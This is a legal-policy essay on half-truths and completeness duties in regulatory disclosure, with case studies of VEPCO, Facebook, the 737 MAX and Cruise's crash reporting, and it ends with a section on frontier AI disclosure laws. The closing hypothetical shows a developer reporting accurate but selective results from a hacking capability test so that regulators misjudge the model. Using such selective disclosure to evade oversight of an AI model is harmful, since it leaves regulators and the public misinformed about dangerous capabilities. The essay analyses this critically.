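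On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit unanimously rejected an Appointments Clause challenge to the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions in United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates. The argument was that a relator exercises government power and so must be an "officer of the United States", whom the Constitution requires the government to appoint, but relators appoint themselves by filing a complaint. The court held that a relator is not an officer because a relator does not hold a "continuing position established by law" (quoted in King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Holds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Do Not Violate the Appointments*, 2026). Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that the Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected the same challenge.

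Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that the judges sent two other questions back to the trial court. The defendants argue that private lawsuits on the government's behalf violate the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause, which requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Similar challenges were also before the Third and Fifth Circuits in September 2026, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

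A ruling against relators would leave the Act's definition of fraud intact. The government could still sue, but it would have to find and pay for the cases itself. That would matter most for half-truths, because an outsider who reads an accurate but incomplete document has little reason to suspect anything, and the people who know what is missing usually work for the company.

### No claim, no liability

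Escobar governs claims for money. A safety filing that only asks a regulator for permission falls outside the False Claims Act, however misleading it is, unless someone can connect it to a government contract or reimbursement.

Suppose the valve firm wins approval by reporting "eight successful tests" and then sells 500 valves to an army base. If its invoice describes them as "approved safety valves", the invoice is a claim that makes a specific representation. The valves are in fact approved, so a relator would have to argue that the firm obtained the approval by deception. Under the First Circuit's approach, that argument would probably fail unless the agency had taken official action, such as withdrawing its approval.

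The relator would have a better case if the firm had switched to a cheaper seal after the agency approved the valve. The invoice would then describe the valves as approved when the firm was delivering something else, much as the Gilead relators alleged about the HIV drugs. The firm could also be liable without billing the government itself, because the Act covers anyone who causes another person to present a false claim. The claims in Harman's case came from states seeking reimbursement from the FHWA, and those for Onyx came from hospitals billing CMS.

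Even when there is a claim for payment, the relator must show that the omitted fact was material to the decision to pay it. A fact that matters to safety may not be material to payment. For example, a payment office that reimburses every approved product may never look at test results, and the two failures would then matter to it only through their effect on the approval.

Wire fraud has a similar limit. In Kousisis the Supreme Court repeated that the offence does not cover schemes aimed only at the government's regulatory power, such as tricking it into issuing a gaming licence. An approval for a valve or a decision about pilot training seems to belong in the same category. This is why prosecutors had to tie Forkner's statements to the airlines' money. The Court contrasted wire fraud with section 371 (conspiracy to defraud the United States) and section 1001 (false statements), which do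 not require a scheme to obtain money or property.

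## Rules that require complete information

When a company asks an agency only for permission, prosecutors have a lot to prove under the criminal laws that apply. A completeness rule is simpler because it makes omitting relevant information a violation, even if nothing the company said was misleading.

Suppose the valve firm writes "eight successful tests" to an agency that requires complete information. The agency must show that two more tests failed, that the failures were material and that the firm left them out. It doesn't have to show what an official would have inferred from the phrase. The outcome is the same if the firm sends only drawings, although that would be a pure omission under Macquarie. A firm that reports some of its tests therefore no longer faces more legal risk than one that reports none.

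Completeness rules differ mainly in how they treat honest mistakes and in who decides which facts matter.

### A fault under a nuclear plant

The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) applied to build nuclear reactors at North Anna, Virginia. The Atomic Energy Act allowed penalties for "any material false statement" in a licence application. In 1975 a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that VEPCO had made 12 such statements between 1968 and 1973. It fined the company $60,000 as part of the most severe penalties in the board's 13-year history, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). Appeals within the agency later reduced the total to seven statements and $32,500. The remaining statements concerned geological faulting at the site.

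In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit upheld the commission's ruling that a company could break the law at issue without knowing that its statement was false. Everyone in the case accepted that VEPCO had believed its statements and had not been accused of meaning to deceive the NRC, so a fraud case would have failed. The court also upheld the commission's rulings that the law covered "silence regarding issues of major importance to licensing decisions" and that a fact was material if a reasonable member of the NRC's staff should consider it in doing his or her job.

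The omitted facts did not have to change the outcome. In a separate proceeding, an NRC appeal board had found that the site was stable and that the fault was no reason to refuse the construction permits. VEPCO still had to pay, because the staff should have had the chance to consider the fault themselves.

The case also shows that a completeness violation is much easier to prove than a crime. The title of a 1977 Justice Department memorandum recommended against prosecuting VEPCO under section 1001 for failing to disclose the fault. The Fourth Circuit refused to consider the memorandum, calling it irrelevant. Section 1001 requires knowing and willful conduct, so VEPCO's honest belief would have been a serious obstacle for prosecutors.

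The commission cleared VEPCO of 12 other charges. Two of those charges concerned an opinion that a consultant sincerely held and had based on an adequate investigation. The judges added that an applicant could still be liable for stating an opinion it did not hold, or for disguising a false statement as an opinion.

The decision's weakness is that it treats silence as a "false statement", which stretches the meaning of the phrase. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in Thompson that "false" means "not true" would make that reading harder to defend today. The NRC no longer depends on that reading because it has since written a rule that expressly requires completeness.

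### Information the company has identified

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires the information that applicants and licensees give the commission, and the records they must keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Part 53, a newer set of reactor licensing rules, repeats the requirement in nearly the same words (eCFR, *Completeness and accuracy of information*).

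A second paragraph of the 1987 rule requires a company to tell the NRC within two working days about information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. A company violates this paragraph only if it fails to report information that it has itself identified as significant.

That limit gives companies fair notice, which the judges in Safavian thought essential before punishing silence. Companies don't have to guess what an official might later consider important. But the limit also rewards a company for not assessing its own information. If the valve firm's technicians log two failures and nobody assesses what they mean, the firm has identified nothing that it must report. The first paragraph partly closes this gap, since any test summary the firm submits must include the failures if they are material.

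The rule also depends on who is writing. Companies sometimes send the NRC "topical reports", which each cover one safety subject and can support the licensing of several plants. The NRC ended a rulemaking on the accuracy of such submissions, according to the trade publication RadWaste Monitor. Lieberman, who had petitioned for the change, complained that the NRC prohibited only deliberate errors in these reports, not negligent ones. An incomplete topical report could therefore affect several licensing decisions even if its author had not broken the completeness rule.

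### Fines in European merger control

Large mergers need the European Commission's approval, and the Commission relies on the companies to describe their own businesses. Under the EU Merger Regulation of 2004, it can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect or misleading" information in its application. It can fine a company for merely "incomplete" information only when the company is answering a formal decision that orders it to provide the information. If an application is incomplete, the Commission's deadline for deciding does not start to run until the information is complete, but this milder remedy works only if officials notice that something is missing.

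In 2014 Facebook sought the European Commission's approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp. It told the Commission, in its application and again in reply to a question, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that automatic matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million.

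Facebook said that its errors had not been intentional, but negligence was enough for a fine. The approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. As at North Anna, the company was fined over information that had not changed the decision. The fine was well under 1% of the roughly $19 billion that Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp, so it may not have been much of a deterrent.

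Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals, is a clearer case of omission than Facebook, whose answer was closer to a false statement. When the German company Merck bought Sigma-Aldrich in 2015, the two companies won approval by agreeing to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business, which Honeywell bought. Sigma-Aldrich did not tell the Commission about iCap, a research project on packaging for laboratory chemicals that was closely linked to the business for sale. If it had, it would probably have had to hand the project over to Honeywell. In May 2021 the Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for incorrect or misleading information.

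The Commission could treat Sigma-Aldrich's omission of a linked research project as misleading because the company had described the business it was selling and had answered questions about it. Leaving out the project made that description a half-truth. European merger control therefore punishes half-truths without requiring proof of intent, but it does not impose a general duty to provide complete information.

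### Aviation after the 737 MAX

Congress wrote a more specific rule after the two MAX crashes. The law of December 2020, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* as section 44704(e), concerns large passenger and cargo aircraft. It directs the FAA's head, the Administrator, to require manufacturers to submit five kinds of "safety critical information":

- the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the pilots, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed
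- the same details for the autopilot and the automatic throttle, including how they tell pilots which mode they are in
- any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects, or has concluded, would have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome
- any poor handling quality that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- the safety assessments for these systems, and for any others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

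MCAS belongs in the first group, because it moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilots. In its proposed rule *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), the FAA also gives MCAS as an example of the fourth. The 2012 simulator test, in which a Boeing pilot found a slow response to MCAS "catastrophic", might belong in the third, because Boeing could have argued that one pilot's finding was not the company's conclusion.

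The law also requires manufacturers to correct their submissions by disclosing any new information or design change that would "materially alter" what they have already submitted. A company that knowingly violates these requirements faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If someone acting for a manufacturer knowingly makes a false statement about the five subjects, the FAA must also revoke that person's airline pilot's certificate. That provision seems aimed at technical pilots, but it covers only false statements. A pilot who wrote that a system was "outside normal operating envelope" could still argue that the words were literally true.

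Congress told the FAA Administrator to impose the requirements and left their form and timing to the agency. The FAA's proposed rule of January 2024 would make manufacturers submit the information within a year of applying and at least six months before the date they want approval. They would then have three business days to report any discovery that materially altered it. The FAA also changed "any" to "all" in the first category, so that companies would have to provide all the relevant details, "not just selected" ones.

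Under the proposal, companies that already hold an approval would have to submit whatever is "known" and not yet disclosed. A fact would count as known if a current manager, an employee involved in certification or anyone authorised to act for the FAA knew it. This definition avoids the problem of combining pieces of knowledge held by different people across the company. It would also exclude the knowledge of a technician who saw a test fail but had no part in certification.

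In March 2026, more than five years after Congress acted, the FAA was still working on the rule. In the meantime it had been using a temporary notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2023), which was due to be cancelled in November 2024. The FAA issued a second version four months after that date and the current one on 24 March 2026, a week after cancelling the second. The current notice recommends that manufacturers identify safety critical information in their certification plans and keep it up to date, but the FAA says the notice does not have the force of law. Manufacturers therefore had a detailed description of what to disclose but no binding FAA rule on when and how to disclose it.

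### Does telling the Administrator reach the training staff?

Boeing told some of the FAA's airworthiness staff that MCAS had changed, but did not tell the AEG. The new law requires manufacturers to give this information to "the Administrator", which in practice means the agency. A manufacturer could therefore say that it had complied even if it sent a full description to the engineers and nothing to the AEG. However, the duty applies even where the FAA has delegated its work, so the proposed rule would require manufacturers to report to the FAA itself, not to their own employees who act on its behalf.

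Several provisions make it more likely that the training staff would find out. Under both the proposed rule and the current notice, a change "materially alters" earlier information if it could affect an assumption about pilot training. The manufacturer would therefore have to consider training whenever the design changed. Both documents also include minimum training requirements and the data behind the Flight Standardization Board report among the items to schedule as milestones. The notice's stated audience includes the staff of the Aircraft Evaluation Division, which includes the AEG. None of these provisions requires the manufacturer to write to the AEG or the FAA's engineers to forward what they receive.

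The strongest protection is the FAA Administrator's legal duty to ensure that an aircraft's manuals describe any system in the first category and explain how pilots should respond if it fails. If that rule had been in place in 2016, Forkner's request to "Delete MCAS" from the training documents would not have kept the system out of the pilots' manuals. The AEG might still have chosen Level B training based on an old description. But pilots would have had a written account of MCAS, and an AEG official who read the manual could have noticed the discrepancy.

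An agency's staff can also fail to pass on what they learn. A factsheet from BREDL, an environmental campaign group, cites 1977 newspaper reports about North Anna. According to those reports, senior NRC staff knew for several months that VEPCO was building on potentially unsafe ground before they told the board that could stop construction. If the reports were right, a complete disclosure to the staff would not have reached the decision-makers in time. Requiring the manufacturer to also send each safety-critical update to the AEG would be an easy way to avoid such delays.

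### Knowing omissions and honest ones

A more general FAA rule may help the AEG more than the one written with MCAS in mind. *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) took effect on 3 November 2025. It prohibits anyone from knowingly omitting a material fact from a document they submit under most of the FAA's regulations or use to show compliance. The duty applies to each document, so a full account sent to one office would not excuse an incomplete one sent to another.

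The rule would cover the valve firm's letter to the installation office as well as its application to the design office. It would not cover a firm that sent the installation office nothing, because there would be no document from which to omit the failures. It is less certain whether the rule would cover an email like Forkner's, because a lawyer could dispute whether he had "submitted" it under a particular regulation.

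The FAA had first proposed to prohibit unintentional omissions too. Groups representing airlines, pilots and parts suppliers objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems voluntarily. They also complained that a company could lose unrelated approvals because of an error in one document.

Under the final rule, someone who knowingly omits a material fact can face a civil penalty and lose approvals. If the omission was honest, the FAA can only suspend, change or withdraw the approval that depended on the missing fact, or refuse an application. This distinction seems sensible. An approval based on incomplete information may be unsafe even if the mistake was innocent, but fining people for innocent mistakes might well make them report less.

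### Three clauses for frontier AI developers

Lawmakers have begun to write similar clauses for developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law bars these developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

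New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It explicitly prohibits materially false or misleading reports to the regulator (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). The AI Act contains a clause much like the one in the EU's merger rules. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying deficient information.

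| Law | What it prohibits | Where the clause applies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Materially false or misleading" statements | A frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer's statements about whether it follows its own safety framework |
| RAISE Act, as amended | "Materially false or misleading" reports | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, and reports of safety incidents |
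| EU AI Act | "Incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information | Answers to the Commission's requests for documents or information |

Only the European clause contains the word "incomplete". A developer that answers a request accurately but omits one of the requested test results can violate the clause, even if nothing in the answer is misleading. The request also defines what counts as complete, which reduces arguments about relevance. But Commission officials may not request the results of a test they have never heard of.

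The California clause can cover a blog post or an interview as well as a report to the state, because it is not limited to official filings. The word "misleading" extends it to half-truths but not to pure omissions. Other parts of SB 53 fill some of that gap by listing what developers must publish. For each new model, for instance, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Leaving out the results would break that requirement, and a selective summary of them could be misleading.

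SB 53 excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added this exception, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns. The exception is limited because the statement has to meet both conditions. An employee who sincerely believed an outdated test summary, but could easily have checked it, acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. SB 53 might therefore not protect the employee's company, although fraud law would.

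The same law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can see a marked redaction and ask about it, which they could not do if the developer had rewritten the passage to hide the gap.

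### The costs of asking for everything

The obvious way to comply with a completeness rule is to send everything. A company that fears a penalty for omitting a fact, but not for including too many, will tend to over-report, much as Judge Kayatta worried companies would do with the FDA. Officials have limited time and may miss an important fact in a huge file.

A rule that required only a complete file would also allow the valve firm's 900-page submission, despite its misleading summary. A regulator therefore needs a ban on misleading statements as well as a completeness rule. The European AI clause combines the two, and the FAA's 2025 rule partly does so by banning both fraudulent statements and knowing omissions.

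Agencies have tried to limit how much information companies must submit. The NRC requires completeness only in "material respects". The FAA's proposed rule covers details relevant to how a system works, how it fails and whether it is suitable for use. It would not require companies to resubmit information or interview former employees. The current notice excludes speculative design changes, but manufacturers should report a change once it is more likely than not to become part of the aircraft.

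The FAA expects the cost to be minimal because manufacturers already submit most of this information. That argument is plausible for aircraft, which already need extensive safety assessments, though the FAA has some reason to be optimistic about its own proposal. The argument also suggests that the main benefit would come from making companies label safety-critical information, not from making them submit more of it. An international panel found the MAX's documentation "fragmented", so a separate list of safety-critical systems might have been more useful than additional documentation. The cost estimate may not apply to AI developers, who do not have decades of settled practice in documenting how their products fail.

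A short deadline can make it hard to file a complete report. According to Pao and colleagues, the amended RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. After three days, a company may still not know what went wrong, so it would have to either miss the deadline or file an incomplete report. SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports, which is a reasonable solution as long as the company says in its first report what it does not yet know.

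Rules against misleading statements can also encourage vagueness. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest using plain, non-technical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a precise legal definition. This advice is sound for avoiding lawsuits, but it leaves the public with less information. A rule requiring complete information encourages fuller disclosure, but only in the documents it covers.

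No wording removes disputes over relevance. Under the North Anna test, relevance depends on what a reasonable official should consider, so a company has to predict the agency's view and will probably include too much. The second paragraph of the NRC's 1987 rule covers only what the company itself has identified, which means it may include too little. A list like the one Congress wrote for aircraft gives clearer guidance, but legislators tend to list the hazards that have already killed people. The five categories describe MCAS very well but might not describe the cause of the next accident, so a regulator that uses a list also needs a general duty to disclose other material facts.

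## What Cruise showed regulators after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Within a day Cruise had sent a federal regulator a video of the whole accident and a written report that left out the dragging. Although the video showed the dragging, Cruise's regulators said the company had not disclosed it.

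### What Cruise knew by morning

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit the woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, reaching 7 mph. Cruise later said that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

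At 3:45 a.m. Matthew Wood, a Cruise engineer, posted in a company chat channel that the car seemed to have moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where this was discussed. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras, one of which showed the dragging.

These details come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state utilities commission. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but none of the officials whom Cruise had briefed. The report is therefore better evidence of what Cruise's staff wrote to each other than of what the regulators saw. Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions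 at length but does not cover GM's.

### Four meetings and a phone call

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video at each meeting on 3 October and wait for questions, because "the video speaks for itself". They first showed it to the mayor's transport adviser, over a poor connection. The Cruise vice-president at that meeting later said she had not known about the dragging and did not notice it on the screen. She recalled that the adviser saw the car move again but did not ask about the dragging.

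Cruise's next meeting was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Beforehand, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had drafted an answer in case NHTSA raised it. The team chose to show the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball". But Wood played it from home, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two people recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the dragging, and afterwards a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again".

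Someone at that meeting also said that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Accounts differ on whether Wood or an official said it first. The remark was probably about why rescuers had told Cruise to keep the car still. But officials who had not seen the car's second movement could easily have concluded that it moved only once. If the remark was Wood's, it was a half-truth, although he may not have meant it as one.

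Cruise met the DMV an hour later. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full video, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of Wood's computer did not settle this. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video and that the officials had quite possibly been unable to see the end. Even Cruise's chief legal officer, who sat with the DMV's director during the meeting, said he left it unaware of the dragging. Interviewees said they had heard that another Cruise participant was relieved that the DMV "didn't notice".

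At 3:30 p.m. Cruise showed the video to the city's police, fire and transport agencies, and this time it played properly. Officials noticed the second movement and asked to see the video again. They also asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said it had. Two Cruise employees were also seeing the video for the first time, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

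This meeting is good evidence for Cruise's plan, because it shows that the video could inform people without commentary. Officials who saw the dragging asked about it at once, which suggests that Cruise should have taken the lack of questions from NHTSA and the DMV in the earlier meetings as a sign that they had not seen it. No senior manager brought the teams together to compare the meetings.

A Cruise manager telephoned the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulated Cruise's ride service, and followed talking points that did not mention the dragging. He said that he offered to show the full video and that the analyst, Ashlyn Kong, declined. Kong swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* that he made no such offer. Cruise's internal messages from before the dispute support him. But even if he is right, his account of the accident was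 a half-truth, because an offer to show Kong an upsetting video of a collision gave her no hint that it also showed the dragging.

### What Cruise put in writing

NHTSA requires companies to report such crashes within a day and to include "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A Cruise paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging, drafted the report. He sent it for approval to the deputy general counsel and another lawyer, who had both taken part in that morning's meeting with NHTSA. One edit replaced "launched" with "deflected" in the description of how the Nissan knocked the woman in front of the Cruise car. Nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after it had sent NHTSA the full video.

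The report was a half-truth in the ordinary sense. It described the accident on a form that called for an account of what happened after the crash, so a reader would assume that nothing important followed. A court that reads statements in context, as Justice Alito did in the cookie example, might simply call the report false.

In a second report, due ten days after the crash, Cruise said there were "no updates". This may have been literally true, because Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed the first report, but it implied that the first report was complete. The paralegal had asked colleagues for news, and one replied only about the woman's medical condition. No lawyer checked the report. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, after GM urged it to.

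The CPUC sent written questions on 5 October, and Cruise answered on the deadline, 19 October. It wrote that after the impact the car "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition (MRC) by pulling out of the lane". This describes the car's second movement in technical language but omits that a woman was under the car, which makes it the clearest half-truth in Cruise's dealings with regulators. The CPUC had to learn that fact from the full video, which Cruise attached. Dilgassa (2023), the CPUC analyst who handled the request, swore that Cruise had never offered her the video before then.

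The DMV asked on 10 October for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the agency a longer video from six cameras, without the low front views that captured the impact and the second movement most clearly. Officials asked for the nine-camera version, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

### "A complete stop"

Reporters received the least complete account. Just after midnight, Cruise's communications staff, who did not yet know about the dragging, drafted a line saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They also showed reporters a 21-second clip that left out the dragging. Senior managers discussed the dragging at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to change the company's public account. Staff kept giving out the line and showing the clip into the afternoon, and CNBC and ABC News reported that the car had stopped.

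When a Forbes reporter asked on 5 October whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise decided not to add to its original statement. It stopped using that statement only on 13 October, after a company lawyer objected to it.

Quinn Emanuel calls the line inaccurate, but by the DMV's account the car did come to a complete stop before it moved again. Cruise could have added "and then drove another 20 feet with her underneath" without contradicting itself, so the line was a half-truth rather than a lie. It was honest when staff drafted it, but not after the morning meetings, at least from those who knew about the meetings. Cruise's head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That might have justified saying nothing, but Cruise had already made a statement.

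Cruise came closest to an outright falsehood in a blog post by its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, on 24 October. The post acknowledged the dragging and said that shortly after the accident the company had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video". The CPUC had received the video only five days earlier, at its own request. About an hour before the post appeared, the manager who had telephoned Kong told a colleague, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer." Vogt may not have known about that exchange, in which case the post was wrong but not a lie.

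### Available or disclosed?

Cruise could best defend its dealings with NHTSA, which received the full video before the written report. Cruise's head of federal affairs argued that NHTSA could have asked questions in the meeting or after receiving the video. NHTSA learned about the dragging from the video, so any deception of the agency was brief.

A fact is available if the recipient can find it by looking, but it counts as disclosed here only if an attentive recipient who relies on the company's account will learn it. Cruise met this standard in its meeting with the city agencies because the video played clearly and Cruise confirmed what it showed. It did not meet the standard in its report to NHTSA, since anyone who relied on the report would have thought that the accident ended with the impact. Cruise knew which few seconds of the video mattered and could have pointed them out in one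 sentence.

Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute over which video the DMV saw "beside the point", because Cruise should have explained the dragging in any case. Cruise did have that duty, but the dispute still matters to whether it deceived the DMV. If the officials saw the dragging clearly, they were not deceived, however poor the briefing, but if the video failed, Cruise's spoken summary was a half-truth, and Cruise did not correct the officials' mistake afterwards.

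### The penalties and the question of intent

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023, effective immediately, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In its order, the DMV cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement at the meeting on 3 October. It did not have to show that Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems. Vogt left in November, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24% in December.

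The CPUC ordered Cruise on 1 December to answer a charge of "misleading the Commission through omission", as Autoblog's *GM Cruise could be sanctioned for misleading regulator over dragging pedestrian* (2023) reported. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024), and offered to pay $75,000. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the final settlement.

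| Date | Authority | Amount | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Settled the charges of incomplete information and misleading public comments |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Two years of extra reporting, which NHTSA could extend by a year |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Three-year deferred prosecution agreement, with a safety compliance programme |

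The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which probably mattered much less to Cruise than losing its permits. As part of its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added necessary details to four of them, all involving low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It found it implausible that Cruise would send the full video to NHTSA while trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. Cruise had also confirmed the dragging to three city agencies, any of which might have told the DMV. The DMV did learn about it from another agency.

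Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for the crime of providing a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors acknowledged that Cruise had sent the video the same day, but said that leaving out the dragging made the report "inaccurate and incomplete" given NHTSA's requirements.

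The two accounts can be reconciled, because Quinn Emanuel's argument is strongest for the meetings, where Cruise tried to play the video, while the charge concerned the written report. No court tested Cruise's admission, and in their announcement the prosecutors did not name the employees who had the intent. The evidence better fits a plan to disclose that staff dropped when nobody asked questions than a plan to conceal from the start. But the internet connection does not excuse staff who knew that the video had cut out and still told NHTSA and the DMV nothing more.

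### The investors' suit

Investors received the same account as the press. They sued GM, Cruise and several executives in December 2023, in a case originally named Shamoon v. General Motors. On 28 March 2025 Shalina Kumar, a federal judge in Michigan, let part of the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025) reports that she found it plausible that Cruise and its cofounder had misdirected investors after the accident "to cover up the truth". At that stage she had to decide only whether the investors' allegations were plausible.

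Some claims concerned how Cruise had described its technology. Kumar dismissed those about the phrase "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean no safety driver was in the car. She allowed claims about "Level 4" autonomy, because an industry standard defines that term. She also allowed claims about a statement that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", because the defendants did not dispute that people helped operate them, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

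Kumar compared Cruise's public statements about the accident with the regulatory record, as Pao and colleagues describe, and found the gaps large enough to support allegations of both falsity and scienter. Pao and colleagues advise companies to keep their public and regulatory accounts consistent. Consistency would not have been enough here, because Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA as well as its statements to the press. The contradiction became visible only when the DMV published the full account.

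In February 2026 the court reconsidered and dismissed all remaining claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, Paul, Weiss. The case continued, and by 1 June 2026 the investors were asking the court to certify them as a class, according to *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023), a case page that Law360 keeps up to date.

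## Partial disclosure of AI safety findings

Cruise gave regulators, reporters and investors different accounts of one accident. Frontier AI developers describe their safety tests to even more audiences, and some laws require them to tell one audience things they are allowed to withhold from another.

### Who receives what

The fullest public account of a new AI model is usually its system card, in which the developer describes how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and lets them use the system card as that report.

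Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. Legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements while narrowing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

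New York will require similar confidential summaries starting in 2027. Pao and colleagues also describe a new Connecticut law that requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk. Directors who receive these summaries will find it harder to argue that nobody senior knew of the reported risks.

Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, mostly work with developers by agreement. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents. Private evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sometimes see more than either. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Investors mainly get securities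 filings, which describe risks to the business.

With so many channels, two accurate accounts of the same test will often differ. The difference alone is poor evidence of bad faith, so judging each account requires comparing it with what its own reader needs to know.

### Three set-ups out of twenty

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into a simulated company network without human help. It tries 20 set-ups, each with a different combination of tools, instructions and time. The model has an hour in 16 of them and a day in the other four. It breaks in only in three of the day-long set-ups. The developer then tells six readers about the tests, and everything it tells them is accurate.

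| Reader | What the developer provides | What the reader will probably infer |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A system card stating that "the model did not break in during our standard tests" | The model cannot do this |
| State emergency office | A summary stating that "the model broke in under 3 of 20 set-ups" | The model succeeds now and then, in no particular pattern |
| Government testing institute | Access to the model, and files for the 16 "standard set-ups" | These are the set-ups the developer used |
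| EU AI Office, which asked for all results | Results from the 16 hour-long set-ups | The developer has answered in full |
| Private evaluator | The full log, if the developer can approve what the evaluator publishes | The model can probably break in when it has a day |
| Investors | A filing stating that "we may discover dangerous capabilities that delay our products" | The developer has not discovered any yet |

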